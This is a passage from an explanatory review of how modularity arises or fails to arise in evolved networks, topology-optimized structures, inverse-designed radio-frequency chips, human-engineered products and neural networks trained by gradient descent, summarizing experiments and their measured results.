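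Recommending a division works only if the user knows a good one. The same researchers also evolved controllers for a simulated six-legged robot and recommended grouping the outputs by type of joint movement. Only 42% of the controllers adopted that grouping, and they performed about as well as controllers rewarded for Q, none of which adopted it. Controllers rewarded for diverse divisions did best.

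Another test removed the structure from the retina problem by choosing the 64 "yes" images at random. Rewards for Q and for the left–right division then made performance worse than no structural reward. Modularity hurts performance in this case, as one would expect when the parts of a task need to interact. The reward for diversity still helped.

Munn and Gallagher (2022), in *Modularity in NEAT Reinforcement Learning Networks*, also found no clear benefit from rewarding Q. They used NEAT, a popular algorithm that evolves both a network's wiring and its connection strengths. On a task in which a simulated robot had to walk on two legs, larger rewards for Q made the networks more modular but did not significantly improve the robot's walking.

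Their other finding conflicts with the usual claim that evolution towards a fixed goal produces entangled networks. Q rose over the generations on all three tasks without any reward for modularity, and on two it kept rising after performance had levelled off. Munn and Gallagher suggest that NEAT may have a built-in bias towards modular wiring. Q may also have risen simply because NEAT adds units as it runs, which tends to raise raw Q. A rescaled score such as Qm would help distinguish these explanations.

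### Additive and multiplicative mutations

All of these rewards change what the search selects for. Friedlander and colleagues left the goal unchanged and compared additive and multiplicative mutations of connection strengths.

Their simplest example has two connections, x and y, and a fitness of

F = −(x + y − 1)²

Every point on the line x + y = 1 is equally good, and populations reached the line with both additive and multiplicative mutations. They spread out along it when mutations were additive, but when mutations were multiplicative they gathered near its two ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one of the connections is almost absent.

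Mutations that multiply a connection's strength barely change it when the connection is weak, so connection strengths in the population accumulate near zero. Suppose one has fallen to 0.01. Adding a random number of typical size 0.1 will probably make the connection several times stronger, possibly with the opposite sign. Multiplying by a random number between about 0.9 and 1.1 changes the strength by only about 0.001.

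A second, smaller effect tends to shrink connections. If multiplying by 0.5 and by 1.5 are equally likely, one of each leaves a connection at 0.75 of its original strength. To check whether this caused the sparsity, Friedlander and colleagues tried a rule under which doubling was as likely as halving, and sparse networks still evolved. A weak connection can keep halving indefinitely without doing much harm, whereas selection stops it from doubling for long.

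In the two-layer problem AB = G, both additive and multiplicative mutations led to good solutions. When G was the identity matrix, additive mutations produced a first layer that mixed the signals and a second that unmixed them. Multiplicative mutations made both A and B diagonal, so each signal had its own path, and when G consisted of separate blocks, A and B developed the same blocks.

Sparseness and modularity came apart when the goal itself was not modular. For a D × D goal with no zero entries, multiplicative mutations produced matrices with D² − D zeros between them, which is the most that a perfect solution can have. For example,

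[(1, 0), (½, 1)] × [(2, 1), (0, ½)] = [(2, 1), (1, 1)]

has two zeros, the maximum for D = 2, but signals still cross from one path to the other. The mutation rule removes unnecessary connections, and whether modules remain depends on which connections the task needs.

Modules evolved without a connection cost or a changing goal, which supports the view that ordinary mutation rules are part of the reason evolved designs are entangled. However, selection had to be fairly lenient. Populations often got stuck on a mediocre non-modular solution, and escaping required strengthening a new connection before the old one had faded, which made the network temporarily less modular. Friedlander and colleagues found that very strict selection prevented such escapes. The time needed to evolve modules grew roughly as D^1.2, where D is the number of signals, so doubling the number of signals multiplied the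 time by about 2.3.

These models are linear, and their connections can fade gradually. In the main retina experiments, connection strengths were whole numbers between −2 and 2, so a connection had to disappear in a single step. That may partly explain why making removal more common didn't help there. Friedlander and colleagues expected multiplicative mutations to help varying goals produce modules under a wider range of conditions, but they did not test this.

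### Systems with no obvious connection cost

Nerve fibres and blood vessels take up space and material, which explains why evolution would limit them. The benefit to a cell of having fewer interactions among its genes and proteins is less obvious, because a signalling molecule in a bacterium can diffuse to its target without a physical connection. The gene network of *E. coli* is nevertheless modular by the usual measures.

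Clune and colleagues suggested several hidden connection costs. Extra steps in a signalling pathway might delay an urgent response. Only so many regulatory proteins can bind to the stretch of DNA near a gene, and a longer stretch takes more time and material to copy. A protein also has limited surface area for other proteins to attach to. These costs are plausible, but Clune and colleagues proposed them as topics for future work. The strongest evidence that organisms minimize connections still comes from nervous systems and blood vessels, and even for brains, Mengistu and colleagues call the strength of this selection an open question.

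Multiplicative mutations could explain modularity without a connection cost. How tightly two molecules bind depends exponentially on the energy of the bond between them. Mutations tend to add to or subtract from that energy, so they multiply the strength of the interaction. If most biological mutations work this way, the additive rule in many simulations could make evolution look more prone to entanglement than it is. Multiplicative mutations would also fit the sparseness of gene networks in bacteria and yeast, which contain less than 1% of the possible interactions.

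The objection therefore limits how much of biology a connection cost can explain, but it doesn't invalidate the simulations. A connection cost could explain much of the modularity of brains, while mutation and specialization matter more in gene networks. Clune and colleagues expected several causes, and suggested that a connection cost might create the first modules, which selection for adaptability could then build on.

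The mutation explanation will be difficult to test in living things. Friedlander and colleagues could not think of a biological experiment that would compare the two rules, because biological mutations are already multiplicative. Apart from further simulations, they suggested testing the explanation in electronics or mechanics.

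## Structures and devices designed by engineering optimizers

Engineers use optimizers to design mechanical parts and electronic devices. Many of these optimizers follow a gradient instead of making random mutations, so their results help show whether only evolution produces entangled designs. But the designs must also meet physical limits on weight, size and power, which might lead to entanglement whatever method an engineer used.

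### How topology optimization works

Topology optimization decides where in a region of space to put material. The engineer specifies the supports, the loads and the amount of material available. The program divides the region into small elements and gives each one a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The standard problem is

minimize fᵀu

subject to K(ρ)u = f, a limit on the total volume of material, and 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1

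The vector f lists the forces on the structure, and u lists how far each point moves under them. The matrix K describes the stiffness of the whole structure and depends on the densities. Engineers call fᵀu the *compliance*. It is the sum of each force times the distance its point of application moves, so a low compliance means a stiff structure.

*Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (Tyburec, Doškář and colleagues, 2021) uses a common rule in which an element's stiffness rises with the cube of its density. A half-dense element then uses half as much material as a solid one but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. This steers the search towards designs made of solid and empty elements, which a factory can produce.

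Each iteration has four steps:

1. Solve K(ρ)u = f to find how the current design deforms.
2. Calculate, for each element, how much a little extra material there would reduce the compliance.
3. Average these benefits over neighbouring elements, which prevents checkerboard patterns.
4. Add material where the benefit is high and remove it where the benefit is low, keeping the total within the limit.

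The second step needs no further simulation. Differentiating K(ρ)u = f with the load held fixed gives

∂(fᵀu)/∂ρₑ = −uᵀ(∂K/∂ρₑ)u

for element e, so the displacements from the first step are enough to rank every element. In the fourth step, the program multiplies each density by the square root of its benefit and then rescales all of them to fit the volume limit. No density may change by more than 0.1 in one iteration.

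Suppose two bars side by side hold up a load of 1. Their densities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the total density cannot exceed 1. Their combined stiffness is 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, so the compliance is 1/0.28 ≈ 3.57. Both bars stretch by the same amount, so the benefit of extra material is proportional to the square of the density, which is 0.36 for the first bar and 0.16 for the second. Multiplying each density by the square root of its bar's benefit, then rescaling so the total is 1, gives densities of 0.69 and 0.31 and lowers the compliance to 2.77. Further iterations put all the material into the first bar.

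The objective measures the stiffness of the whole structure and has no term for the number of parts, the number of places where they touch, or whether anyone could replace one. Each element's benefit depends on u, and therefore on the density of every other element, so the program tunes all the elements jointly.

The volume limit acts somewhat like the connection cost in the retina experiments. In a truss, which is a framework of straight bars, the limit applies to the sum of each bar's length times its cross-sectional area. It produces sparse structures, but there is no reason to expect it to produce modules here, because holding up a single load has no separate subtasks. An optimized beam is therefore weak evidence that optimizers overlook natural divisions. It is more useful for measuring how much dividing the structure would reduce its performance.

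### The cost of repeated blocks

Some researchers have had optimizers design structures from a small set of repeated blocks, which they call modules. Repeated blocks are easier to mass-produce and reuse. But the blocks in a beam still exert large forces on their neighbours, so they are not modules in the sense of parts that interact weakly. These studies measure how much performance a structure loses from standardizing its parts, which may differ from the loss from separating them.

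In *Modular-topology optimization with Wang tilings*, Tyburec, Zeman and colleagues (2020) divided a truss beam into 24 squares and filled each with one of 16 standard blocks. A solver can find the best bar thicknesses exactly for any arrangement of blocks, so they checked all 524,288 distinct left-right symmetric arrangements. The best unrestricted beam had a compliance of 61.9, and the best modular one had 62.7, or 1.3% worse. The average arrangement had 107.7, and a beam made from a single repeated block had 191.2.

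The arrangement of the blocks therefore mattered far more than the use of standard blocks. However, the best design used 13 kinds of load-bearing block in 24 positions, so there was little repetition. The loss in performance was also larger on harder problems. With the same beam cut into 96 squares, the best design found was 17% worse than the unrestricted one, and for an L-shaped structure with two different loads it was 45% worse. These problems had too many arrangements to check them all, so better ones may exist.

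In 2021, Tyburec and colleagues moved from trusses to solid material, and from beams to mechanisms that work by bending. An inverter had to turn a push at one end into a movement in the opposite direction at the other, and a gripper had to close its jaws when pushed. They allowed between one and four kinds of edge at which blocks could meet, and more kinds of edge meant more block types. The table gives the loss compared with an unrestricted design, with the number of block types in brackets. The loss is extra compliance for the beam and lost output movement for the mechanisms.

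| Kinds of edge | Beam | Inverter | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 175% (1) | does not work (1) | 89% (1) |
| Two | 138% (12) | 69% (11) | 65% (13) |
| Three | 51% (29) | 26% (26) | 36% (22) |
| Four | 41% (46) | 11% (41) | 5% (43) |

Tyburec and colleagues put the gripper's smallest loss at under 2%, but their own output figures, 0.606 against 0.636, imply about 5%.

With four kinds of edge, the mechanisms lost much less than the beam, but they also reused their blocks less. Each block type appears about twice on average in the mechanisms and about eight times in the beam, which has 384 positions. *Modular Mechanism Design Optimization in Large-Scale Systems with Manufacturing Cost Considerations* (Lee and Kang, 2025) describes a similar problem in families of factory robots, where a shared design has to cope with the most demanding task in its group and is therefore over-specified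 for all the others.

Some of the measured performance loss comes from the search rather than from the blocks. Tyburec and colleagues also designed a set of 44 block types for building both the inverter and the gripper. From their standard starting point, the resulting pair was 38% worse than an unrestricted pair. A different starting point, with the same arrangement of blocks, reduced the loss to 27%. Starting from a uniform spread of material gave a loss of 54% and an inverter that did not work. The unrestricted designs come from the same kind of search, so they may not be the best possible either.

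Repeating blocks also lowered the gripper's peak stress, although the objective did not reward this. The unrestricted gripper bent at a few highly stressed hinges, while the block designs spread the bending over more hinges. Even with 43 block types, the peak stress was 4% lower. In the beam, however, the peak stress was 21% higher with 46 block types than in the unrestricted design.

### Structures made of joined parts

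Splitting a structure into components that a factory can make separately is closer to modularity in the ordinary sense. Zhou, Nomura and Saitou (2019) note in *Anisotropic multicomponent topology optimization for additive manufacturing with build orientation design* that topology optimization usually assumes a single piece. Their program chooses the overall shape, the boundaries between components and the direction a 3D printer builds each component. The direction matters because printed material is less stiff across its layers than along them.

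The program models each joint as a thin layer with its own stiffness. For a small bridge, the compliance was 1.36 with joints softer than the printed material and 0.69 with joints stiffer than it. In the second case, the program made the joints longer and put joint material where the load was applied, in effect using the joints as reinforcement. So even a program that has to divide a design into components may produce larger interfaces if stiffness is the only objective. Zhou and colleagues did not penalize joint length, though they suggest doing so in future to represent assembly cost.

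Zhou and colleagues limited the stress in the joints of an L-shaped bracket. The joints then moved away from the sharp corner, where stress concentrates, and compliance rose from 5.24 to 5.36, or about 2%. This increase comes from protecting the joints, and having joints at all could change compliance by more or less than that. They also optimized a one-piece cantilever, but did not compare its compliance with that of the assembled version because the result would have depended on the material they assumed for the single piece.

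Joints can also allow a design to outperform the best one that can be manufactured as a single part. One of the assemblies was a hollow structure whose three components formed a fully closed shell, which a 3D printer could not have made in one piece.

Cutting up an optimal one-piece structure may not produce an optimal assembly, because the best shape depends on where the joints are (Zhou, Hamza and Saitou, 2013). Several later programs therefore optimize shapes and joints together. *Simultaneous optimization of composite shells, metallic components and their joints* (Schneider, Ambrozkiewicz and Kriegesmann) does this for metal parts attached to composite shells.

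Engineers have to add other properties of an interface to the problem explicitly. *Simultaneous topology and fastener layout optimization of assemblies considering joint failure* (2020) adds an objective for how a structure performs when some of its joints break. If two of four joints fail, the program minimizes the compliance in the worst of the six possible cases. *Co-design Optimization of Moving Parts for Compliance and Collision Avoidance* (2025) adds a measure of how much moving parts collide, so the program removes material from places where one part would hit another.

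### Free-form radio-frequency devices

Chips that handle wireless signals contain patterned metal structures that guide, split or combine high-frequency waves. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, engineers typically start from a preselected layout of standard units and tune it by repeated trials or from experience.

*AI-Powered Inverse Design of Ku-Band SIW Resonant Structures* (2025) describes one such template, a satellite-frequency filter with metal posts inside a channel. The designer chooses six main dimensions. Widening either of two posts lowers the resonant frequencies, but widening one brings the frequencies closer together and widening the other spreads them apart. A neural network can propose suitable dimensions for a desired response, but it can't depart from the template. The dimensions affect one another even in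 this layout, which follows conventional design rules.

In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed components without a template. Their group, led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University, uses *inverse design*, which works backwards from the desired behaviour to a shape. The program treats the surface as a grid of small cells, as Karahan, Shao and Sengupta describe for antennas in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, so the shape can be almost anything. If each cell is either metal or bare, a 16 × 16 grid allows about 10^77 patterns.

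Simulating the electromagnetic field of every candidate would take too long, so a trained neural network predicts each pattern's *scattering parameters*, which describe how much of a wave entering at one port (a connection point) comes out of that port and each of the others. An algorithm then searches for a pattern whose predicted parameters match the target. Karahan and colleagues report that their method produces designs in minutes, and they use it to design metal structures together with the transistor circuits attached to them.

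The search can be an evolutionary algorithm, such as the one in *Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas* (2026), which evolves symmetrical pixel patterns for frequencies between 5 and 8 GHz and uses a neural network to predict their behaviour. As in Thompson's experiment, the score depends only on external behaviour. Because a predictor replaces the physical device, the search can't rely on the quirks of one chip, but it could rely on the predictor's mistakes. *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* notes that accurate predictors can be hard to train for such large design spaces.

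Scattering parameters describe only behaviour at the ports, so a search based on them does not favour devices with separable internal parts. It can favour isolation between the ports. The four-port antennas are for equipment that sends and receives simultaneously in the same band, where the outgoing signal can drown out the incoming one, and the neural network predicts how strongly the ports affect each other. But two well-isolated ports could still share the same patch of metal.

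Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* reports that the group's designs often outperform traditional chips, which are based on human templates. The new method allows many more shapes, searches them faster and designs the metal together with the transistors, so its better performance does not establish that modularity held the templates back. A fairer test would divide the metal into separate regions, optimize that design just as hard, and measure how much worse it performed.

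The approach has spread since 2024. Sengupta now leads a project with a grant of nearly $10 million to automate the design of wireless chips, and the team plans to use reinforcement learning and diffusion models, a type of generative AI. *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*, from the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, describes how another group used inverse design for a microwave power splitter without starting from a fixed layout.

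Much of the press coverage concerns whether anyone understands these chips. ZME Science, for instance, warned that their "black-box" nature could lead to unforeseen failures and make errors harder to trace. The popular claim that humans cannot understand the chips does not establish how modular they are. Researchers could measure modularity by altering one region of a chip at a time and recording which scattering parameters change.

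### Integral products in human engineering

Human engineers also make products whose parts are hard to separate. *Tradeoff between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products* (Hölttä, Suh and de Weck, 2005) quotes Karl Ulrich's 1995 definitions, which are still a standard reference. In a modular architecture, each function belongs to one component, and the interfaces are decoupled. In an *integral* architecture, functions and components do not match one to one, or the interfaces are coupled, or both.

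In *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2002), MIT engineer Daniel Whitney argues that physics often determines whether a design can be modular. He compares high-power machines with digital chips. A logic gate draws almost no power from the gate before it, so it behaves the same way wherever an engineer connects it. By his figures, about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts into production in three years by combining tested components from a library, while a car with about 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people around four years.

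Machine parts do not have this independence. When a turbine drives a propeller, the propeller's resistance also acts on the turbine. Whitney estimates that isolating the two from each other as well as logic gates are isolated would take a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small cooling fan. Machine parts also do several jobs at once, because a separate part for each job would add size and weight. The case of a car's automatic transmission, for example, carries load, holds fluid, reduces noise and keeps the gears in position.

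Modularity has a drawback in digital chips too, because library components have to fit a grid, which wastes some space. Until about 1980, designers shaped each device to fit the room available. The industry accepted the waste because library components made very large designs manageable. Whitney adds that the more tightly designers pack a chip, the more likely they are to need to check the whole system, for example for heat.

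By this reasoning, radio-frequency chips resemble machines more than microprocessors. Engineers have to match the chips' parts electrically so that power passes efficiently from one to the next, which makes each part's design depend on its neighbours. Princeton University likewise cites overlapping forces as one reason engineers still design wireless chips largely by hand, while much of computer chip design is automatic.

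Whitney argues from physical reasoning and examples. Hölttä and colleagues tried to measure the effect by taking apart two pairs of products from the late 1990s and 2000. Each pair had a portable version and a stationary one.

| | SMI | Functions per component | Density of connections between modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 0.87 | 4.07 | 0.13 |
| Cell phone | 0.78 | 4.64 | 0.25 |
| Desktop computer | 0.87 | 4.43 | 0.03 |
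| Laptop | 0.83 | 6.00 | 0.15 |

The portable product is more integral on all three measures. Connection density is perhaps the most direct measure, but it depends on where the researchers drew the module boundaries, a choice they admit is subjective.

The singular value modularity index (SMI) avoids that problem by measuring only how connections are distributed. It is low when a few components account for most of the pattern. For seven components, it is 0.29 if every component connects to every other, 0.65 if one hub connects to all the rest, and 0.82 if the components form a chain. The SMI and Q therefore measure different things, since Q is exactly 0 for the first two and a chain has no tight groups.

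The cell phone's upper case and the laptop's motherboard each connect to almost every other component. This lowers the SMI of both products, so "integral" in this literature includes some hub-like designs that are much easier to understand than Thompson's circuit.

Two pairs of products are a small sample. In *Degree of modularity in engineering systems and products*, Hölttä-Otto and de Weck (2007) again found that products with tight limits on weight or size tend to be integral. *Metrics for Assessing Coupling Density and Modularity in Complex Products and Systems* applied the SMI to 15 systems and products and reports values from about 0.05 to 0.95 for real products, nearly the whole scale.

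A conventional airliner has wings for lift, a tube for passengers and a tail for control. Boeing's blended-wing concept merges them into one body that helps with all three jobs. Hölttä and colleagues reproduce a Boeing comparison in which the blended-wing design burns 32% less fuel per seat than a conventional one of similar capacity and range. This is a manufacturer's projection for an aircraft that existed only as a concept, but it indicates how much engineers thought they could gain by combining the parts.

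In an MIT lecture, Whitney (2011) placed all real systems somewhere between fully modular and fully integral. Miraglia, in *Systems Architectures and Innovation*, argues that a single scale can mislead, because a system can be both modular and integral. The block-built beams are arguably an example, since they consist of standard parts that depend heavily on each other.

### The optimizer or the requirements

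Human engineers can see natural divisions in a task and have good reasons to follow them, such as easier repairs and upgrades. If they still build integral laptops and transmissions, tight physical requirements must be able to produce integral designs even without an optimizer.

An optimizer can produce a non-modular design even when a modular one would perform almost as well. Many engineers would accept a beam that is 1.3% less stiff if they could build it from standard blocks, but a program that minimizes compliance will return the unrestricted beam even if it is stiffer by only one part in a million.

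Comparing the entangled design with modular designs that the optimizer passed over can distinguish the two causes. If some modular designs are nearly as good, the entanglement comes mainly from the objective, and if all are much worse, it comes mainly from the requirements. The small truss beam suggests the objective is the main cause. The 384-block beam, with its 41% loss, suggests the requirements are, although a better search might reduce that loss. Both results concern repeated blocks, so they are only indirect evidence about parts that interact weakly.

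Relaxing the requirements would not by itself make the optimizer's designs more modular. If an engineer allows more material for a beam, a program that minimizes compliance will use all of it to add stiffness, whereas a human designer might use some of it for bolted joints. To get joints from the program, the engineer would have to set a minimum stiffness and have it optimize something else, such as ease of assembly.

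## Neural networks trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent makes no random mutations that could scatter connections between modules, and the networks it trains are often far larger than those in evolution experiments. Researchers disagree about whether it still produces entangled designs. *Position* (2026), which advocates AI systems that generate the weights of other networks, argues that modern networks decompose into coherent sub-circuits that match reusable functions. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* argues that ordinary training tends to miss modular solutions even when the task is modular.

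The two papers rely on different kinds of evidence. *Position* cites model editing and merging, which suggest that particular skills depend on limited subsets of a network's weights. The other paper looks for separate paths in the wiring. A network could have such subsets without separate paths, especially since *Position* accepts that its modules' boundaries follow no simple layout among the weights. One of the studies that *Position* cites in support of reusable functions also concluded that common networks do not reuse their parts.

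### Clusters without reuse

Image classifiers provided early support for the view that trained networks are modular. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) found that the wiring of these networks often divides well into clusters and that parts of the networks specialize. This held for networks as large as those that classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

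Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested function directly in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, the study that found no reuse. They froze a trained network's weights, gave each weight an on/off switch, and trained the switches on a single subtask with a penalty for leaving them on. The weights still on at the end are the ones the subtask needs.

In one experiment, a network was trained to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between, so the network had specialized to some degree. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which by itself explains part of the low overlap.

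Other networks had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The experimenters presented one pair of numbers at a time, so a single adder could have served both sums, but the networks learned addition separately for each. When the experimenters deleted every weight that the first sum needed, an ordinary layered network's accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, while its accuracy on the second was still 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, the accuracies after deletion were 4% and 96%.

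Two adders that barely affect each other are two modules, so this result is evidence of modularity as well as of wasteful design. But the networks did not reuse a single adder. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because sharing an adder requires routing different inputs to it and routing its outputs to different places, and in a standard network the same weights have to do both the routing and the adding. Whether two operations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were.

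More realistic tasks gave mixed results too. Networks tested on following written commands developed weights specific to particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules covered other combinations. But in image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found sets of weights that each mattered mainly for one class of image.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that behave almost identically but came from different searches. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures without a set target. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and a version of NEAT, the algorithm used in Munn and Gallagher's experiments, produced the next generation.

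These networks are unusually easy to inspect because their only inputs are pixel positions. A researcher can plot a hidden unit's response to every possible input as another picture.

Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and rewrote it as a conventional layered network that performs the same computation. They then gave that architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce every pixel. The resulting skull looked the same, but its left–right symmetry appeared only at the output, and the 12 layers before the output contained a patchwork of irregular patterns. In the Picbreeder network, the symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth.

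Changing single weights showed that the difference affects behaviour. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be a single regularity, such as the symmetry of a face. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*. The double adder in the earlier study was fractured but hardly entangled, so the two faults can occur separately.

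The disorder remained when the networks used standard units instead of Picbreeder's unusual ones, which include sine waves and bell curves. It also appeared in combinations of units, not just single units, and two other Picbreeder pictures gave similar results. However, the main evidence is visual. The study measured how orderly the representations looked and how the pictures responded to changes, but did not score the modularity of the wiring.

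### Why the search's goal may matter more than its method

Evolution, like gradient descent, can produce disorderly networks. Most of the evolution experiments with a fixed goal produced entangled networks, and NEAT apparently did too. In a 2011 study cited by Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets and no human choices. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals that drew the same pictures. Size is only weak evidence of disorder, but this result suggests that NEAT alone did not make the Picbreeder networks orderly.

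The skull's history suggests a mechanism. Symmetry appeared among its ancestors long before anything resembling a skull, followed by a rough face with eyes and a mouth, and later networks inherited both. Gradient descent moved directly towards the finished picture, and nothing made it establish symmetry first.

The Picbreeder result is compatible with the finding that changing goals can favour modules, but it isn't the same effect. Picbreeder's visitors followed whatever interested them rather than alternating between goals built from the same subtasks. People also tend to like symmetry, and NEAT starts with small networks and adds units gradually. The comparison changes all of these things at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

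The domain is also very small. Each network draws one picture and was trained on every pixel of it, so it never had to handle an unseen input. A large model is trained on many examples of the same regularity. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might come to represent their symmetry only once, and they leave that experiment to future work. The skull example shows that a network can produce perfect output with disorderly internal representations, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in larger networks.

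Lehman and Stanley, who had both worked on the 2025 paper, tested in a follow-up whether orderly networks are easier to change. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines the tendency of networks to lose old abilities when they learn new ones.

Their simplest example is the function y = |x|, whose slopes on either side of zero differ only in sign. They built a network by hand in which one weight sets both slopes, and trained others from scratch. They then retrained each network on positive values of x only, first towards a slightly different slope and then back to the original. After many cycles, they measured the error on negative values, which the retraining had never included.

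The hand-built networks forgot much less, and so did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with pictures. Training new networks to imitate the orderly representations also reduced forgetting, which supports the view that the representations were responsible for the improvement. But the networks had this advantage only when the change suited their structure. If the new slope was too far from the old one, gradient descent broke the symmetry even in the hand-built network. The experiment tested the benefits of orderly representations and did not measure modularity.

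### Evidence from language models

Kumar and colleagues argue, partly from behavioural evidence, that large language models may be fractured and entangled too. GPT-3, a 2020 model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the total wrong in all three when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed to replace chosen words in a sentence.

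These tests involve a few attempts on models that are now old, and GPT-4 already handled the animals correctly. The results are also hard to interpret. A model that fails may have two separate procedures for adding, or one procedure that works badly when the context interferes. If it succeeds, it may have unified its procedures or just learned enough separate ones.

Evidence from inside two models also suggests that they handle some regularities piecemeal. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board using many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares. Researchers who traced how the language model Claude adds 36 and 59 found that it relied partly on a rule for approximate sums. These findings leave open whether the weights form modules, since narrow rules could be separate or mixed together in the weights.

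Evidence from inside trained networks also points the other way. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer that learned division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around at 97). It fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve unseen examples, a delay known as *grokking*. During that time, highly regular patterns gradually formed in its activity. Gradient descent can therefore find an orderly solution even when it starts with a disorderly one, although here the problem was very tidy and the process took a long time.

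A more direct test of modularity in a language model would be to remove the weights that one skill needs and measure the effect on other skills, as in the double-addition experiment. Choosing the skills is difficult because nobody has a list of a language model's subtasks comparable to "left side" and "right side" in the retina problem.

### Noise that grows with activity

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (December 2025) found clear evidence that ordinary training misses a modular solution on a task with known subtasks. The network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, with every unit connected to all those in the next layer. Each output was a different nonlinear function of its own input, so a modular solution would consist of four networks side by side.

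Ordinary training produced mixed wiring. The researchers then added random noise to each unit's activity during training, with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the activity. With α = 0, the noise was equally strong in every unit, and the wiring stayed mixed. With α = 1 or 2, more active units were noisier, and the network separated into four paths. The idea came from biological neurons, which also tend to vary more when they are more active.

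For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an average squared error of

ΔL = σ² Σ W²|h|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise, W is the strength of a connection leaving a hidden unit, and the sum covers all such connections. When α = 0, this is just the sum of the squared weights, which doesn't favour modules in the two-layer problem AB = G either. When α is above zero, the cost also depends on which units are active and how strongly the network uses them.

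The researchers turned this formula into a penalty and applied it to every layer instead of adding noise. With α = 2, this penalty produced modular wiring, while the usual penalty on squared weights did not. Penalizing activity alone also produced modular wiring, but left some units permanently inactive. Modules did not appear in a purely linear network with α = 2, and they were weaker with units whose output levels off at high inputs.

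Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches units off, also promoted modular wiring. Switching off a highly active unit causes a larger disturbance than switching off a less active one, so dropout acts like noise that grows with activity. Some standard training methods may therefore already encourage modules, which makes it harder to generalize about "ordinary training".

The penalty also worked on a task that was only partly modular. If two of the four signals had to mix before the nonlinear functions, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept everything separate afterwards, and if they had to mix at the end, it kept them separate until the last layer.

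Stronger noise made the wiring more modular but increased the error on the task. The amount of data needed to find the modules also grew exponentially with the number of subtasks. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples with similar values for every input. The researchers estimate that the number of examples grows roughly as D·m^D, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed to learn one function. With m = 10, and ignoring constant factors, that means 200 examples for two inputs and 40,000 for four. A learner that knew in advance how the task divides into subtasks would need only about 10.

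This study measured structural modularity by finding clusters of units with similar incoming connections. On this task, wiring and function are closely linked, because an output can't depend on an input that has no path to it. In tasks whose subtasks share inputs, separate clusters would be weaker evidence of separate functions.

### Sparsity penalties in networks with several tasks

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, studied a case where the subtasks share inputs. Their networks received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time. Each network had three hidden layers of 300 units and separate output units for each answer. The researchers penalized the absolute size of the weights, which tends to drive many of them to zero, and trained 30 networks at each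 penalty strength.

To test for functional modularity, the experimenters removed weights one at a time, measured how much each answer changed, and selected the most important weights for each answer. They also calculated a score, M, which is higher when each important weight matters mainly for one answer.

At the end of training, the median M in the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with a weak one and 0.883 with one five times stronger. Doubling the stronger penalty made little further difference. The first hidden layer stayed weakly specialized throughout, perhaps because all five calculations can use the same early features. Penalizing squared weights instead of absolute values produced larger and less specialized sets of weights.

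They also kept only the weights for one answer and removed the rest. With the stronger penalty, few weights remained, but they performed about as well on that answer as the full network. Performance on the other answers fell, but those results are hard to interpret because the score counts each correct bit, and random guessing gets half of the bits right.

In the strongest demonstration, Shi and colleagues took the weights for addition and the weights for multiplication from a trained network, fed the output of the first into the second, and obtained a(a + b) without retraining. Another arrangement computed a² and ab separately and then added them. With the stronger sparsity penalties, both arrangements matched or beat the full network. Recombination also worked without a penalty, but the parts were much larger.

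This result complicates the view that gradient descent never reuses anything, but here the experimenters arranged the reuse. They decided which parts to connect and converted each output back into clean bits. The networks in the double-addition experiment had to learn the routing themselves and failed to do so.

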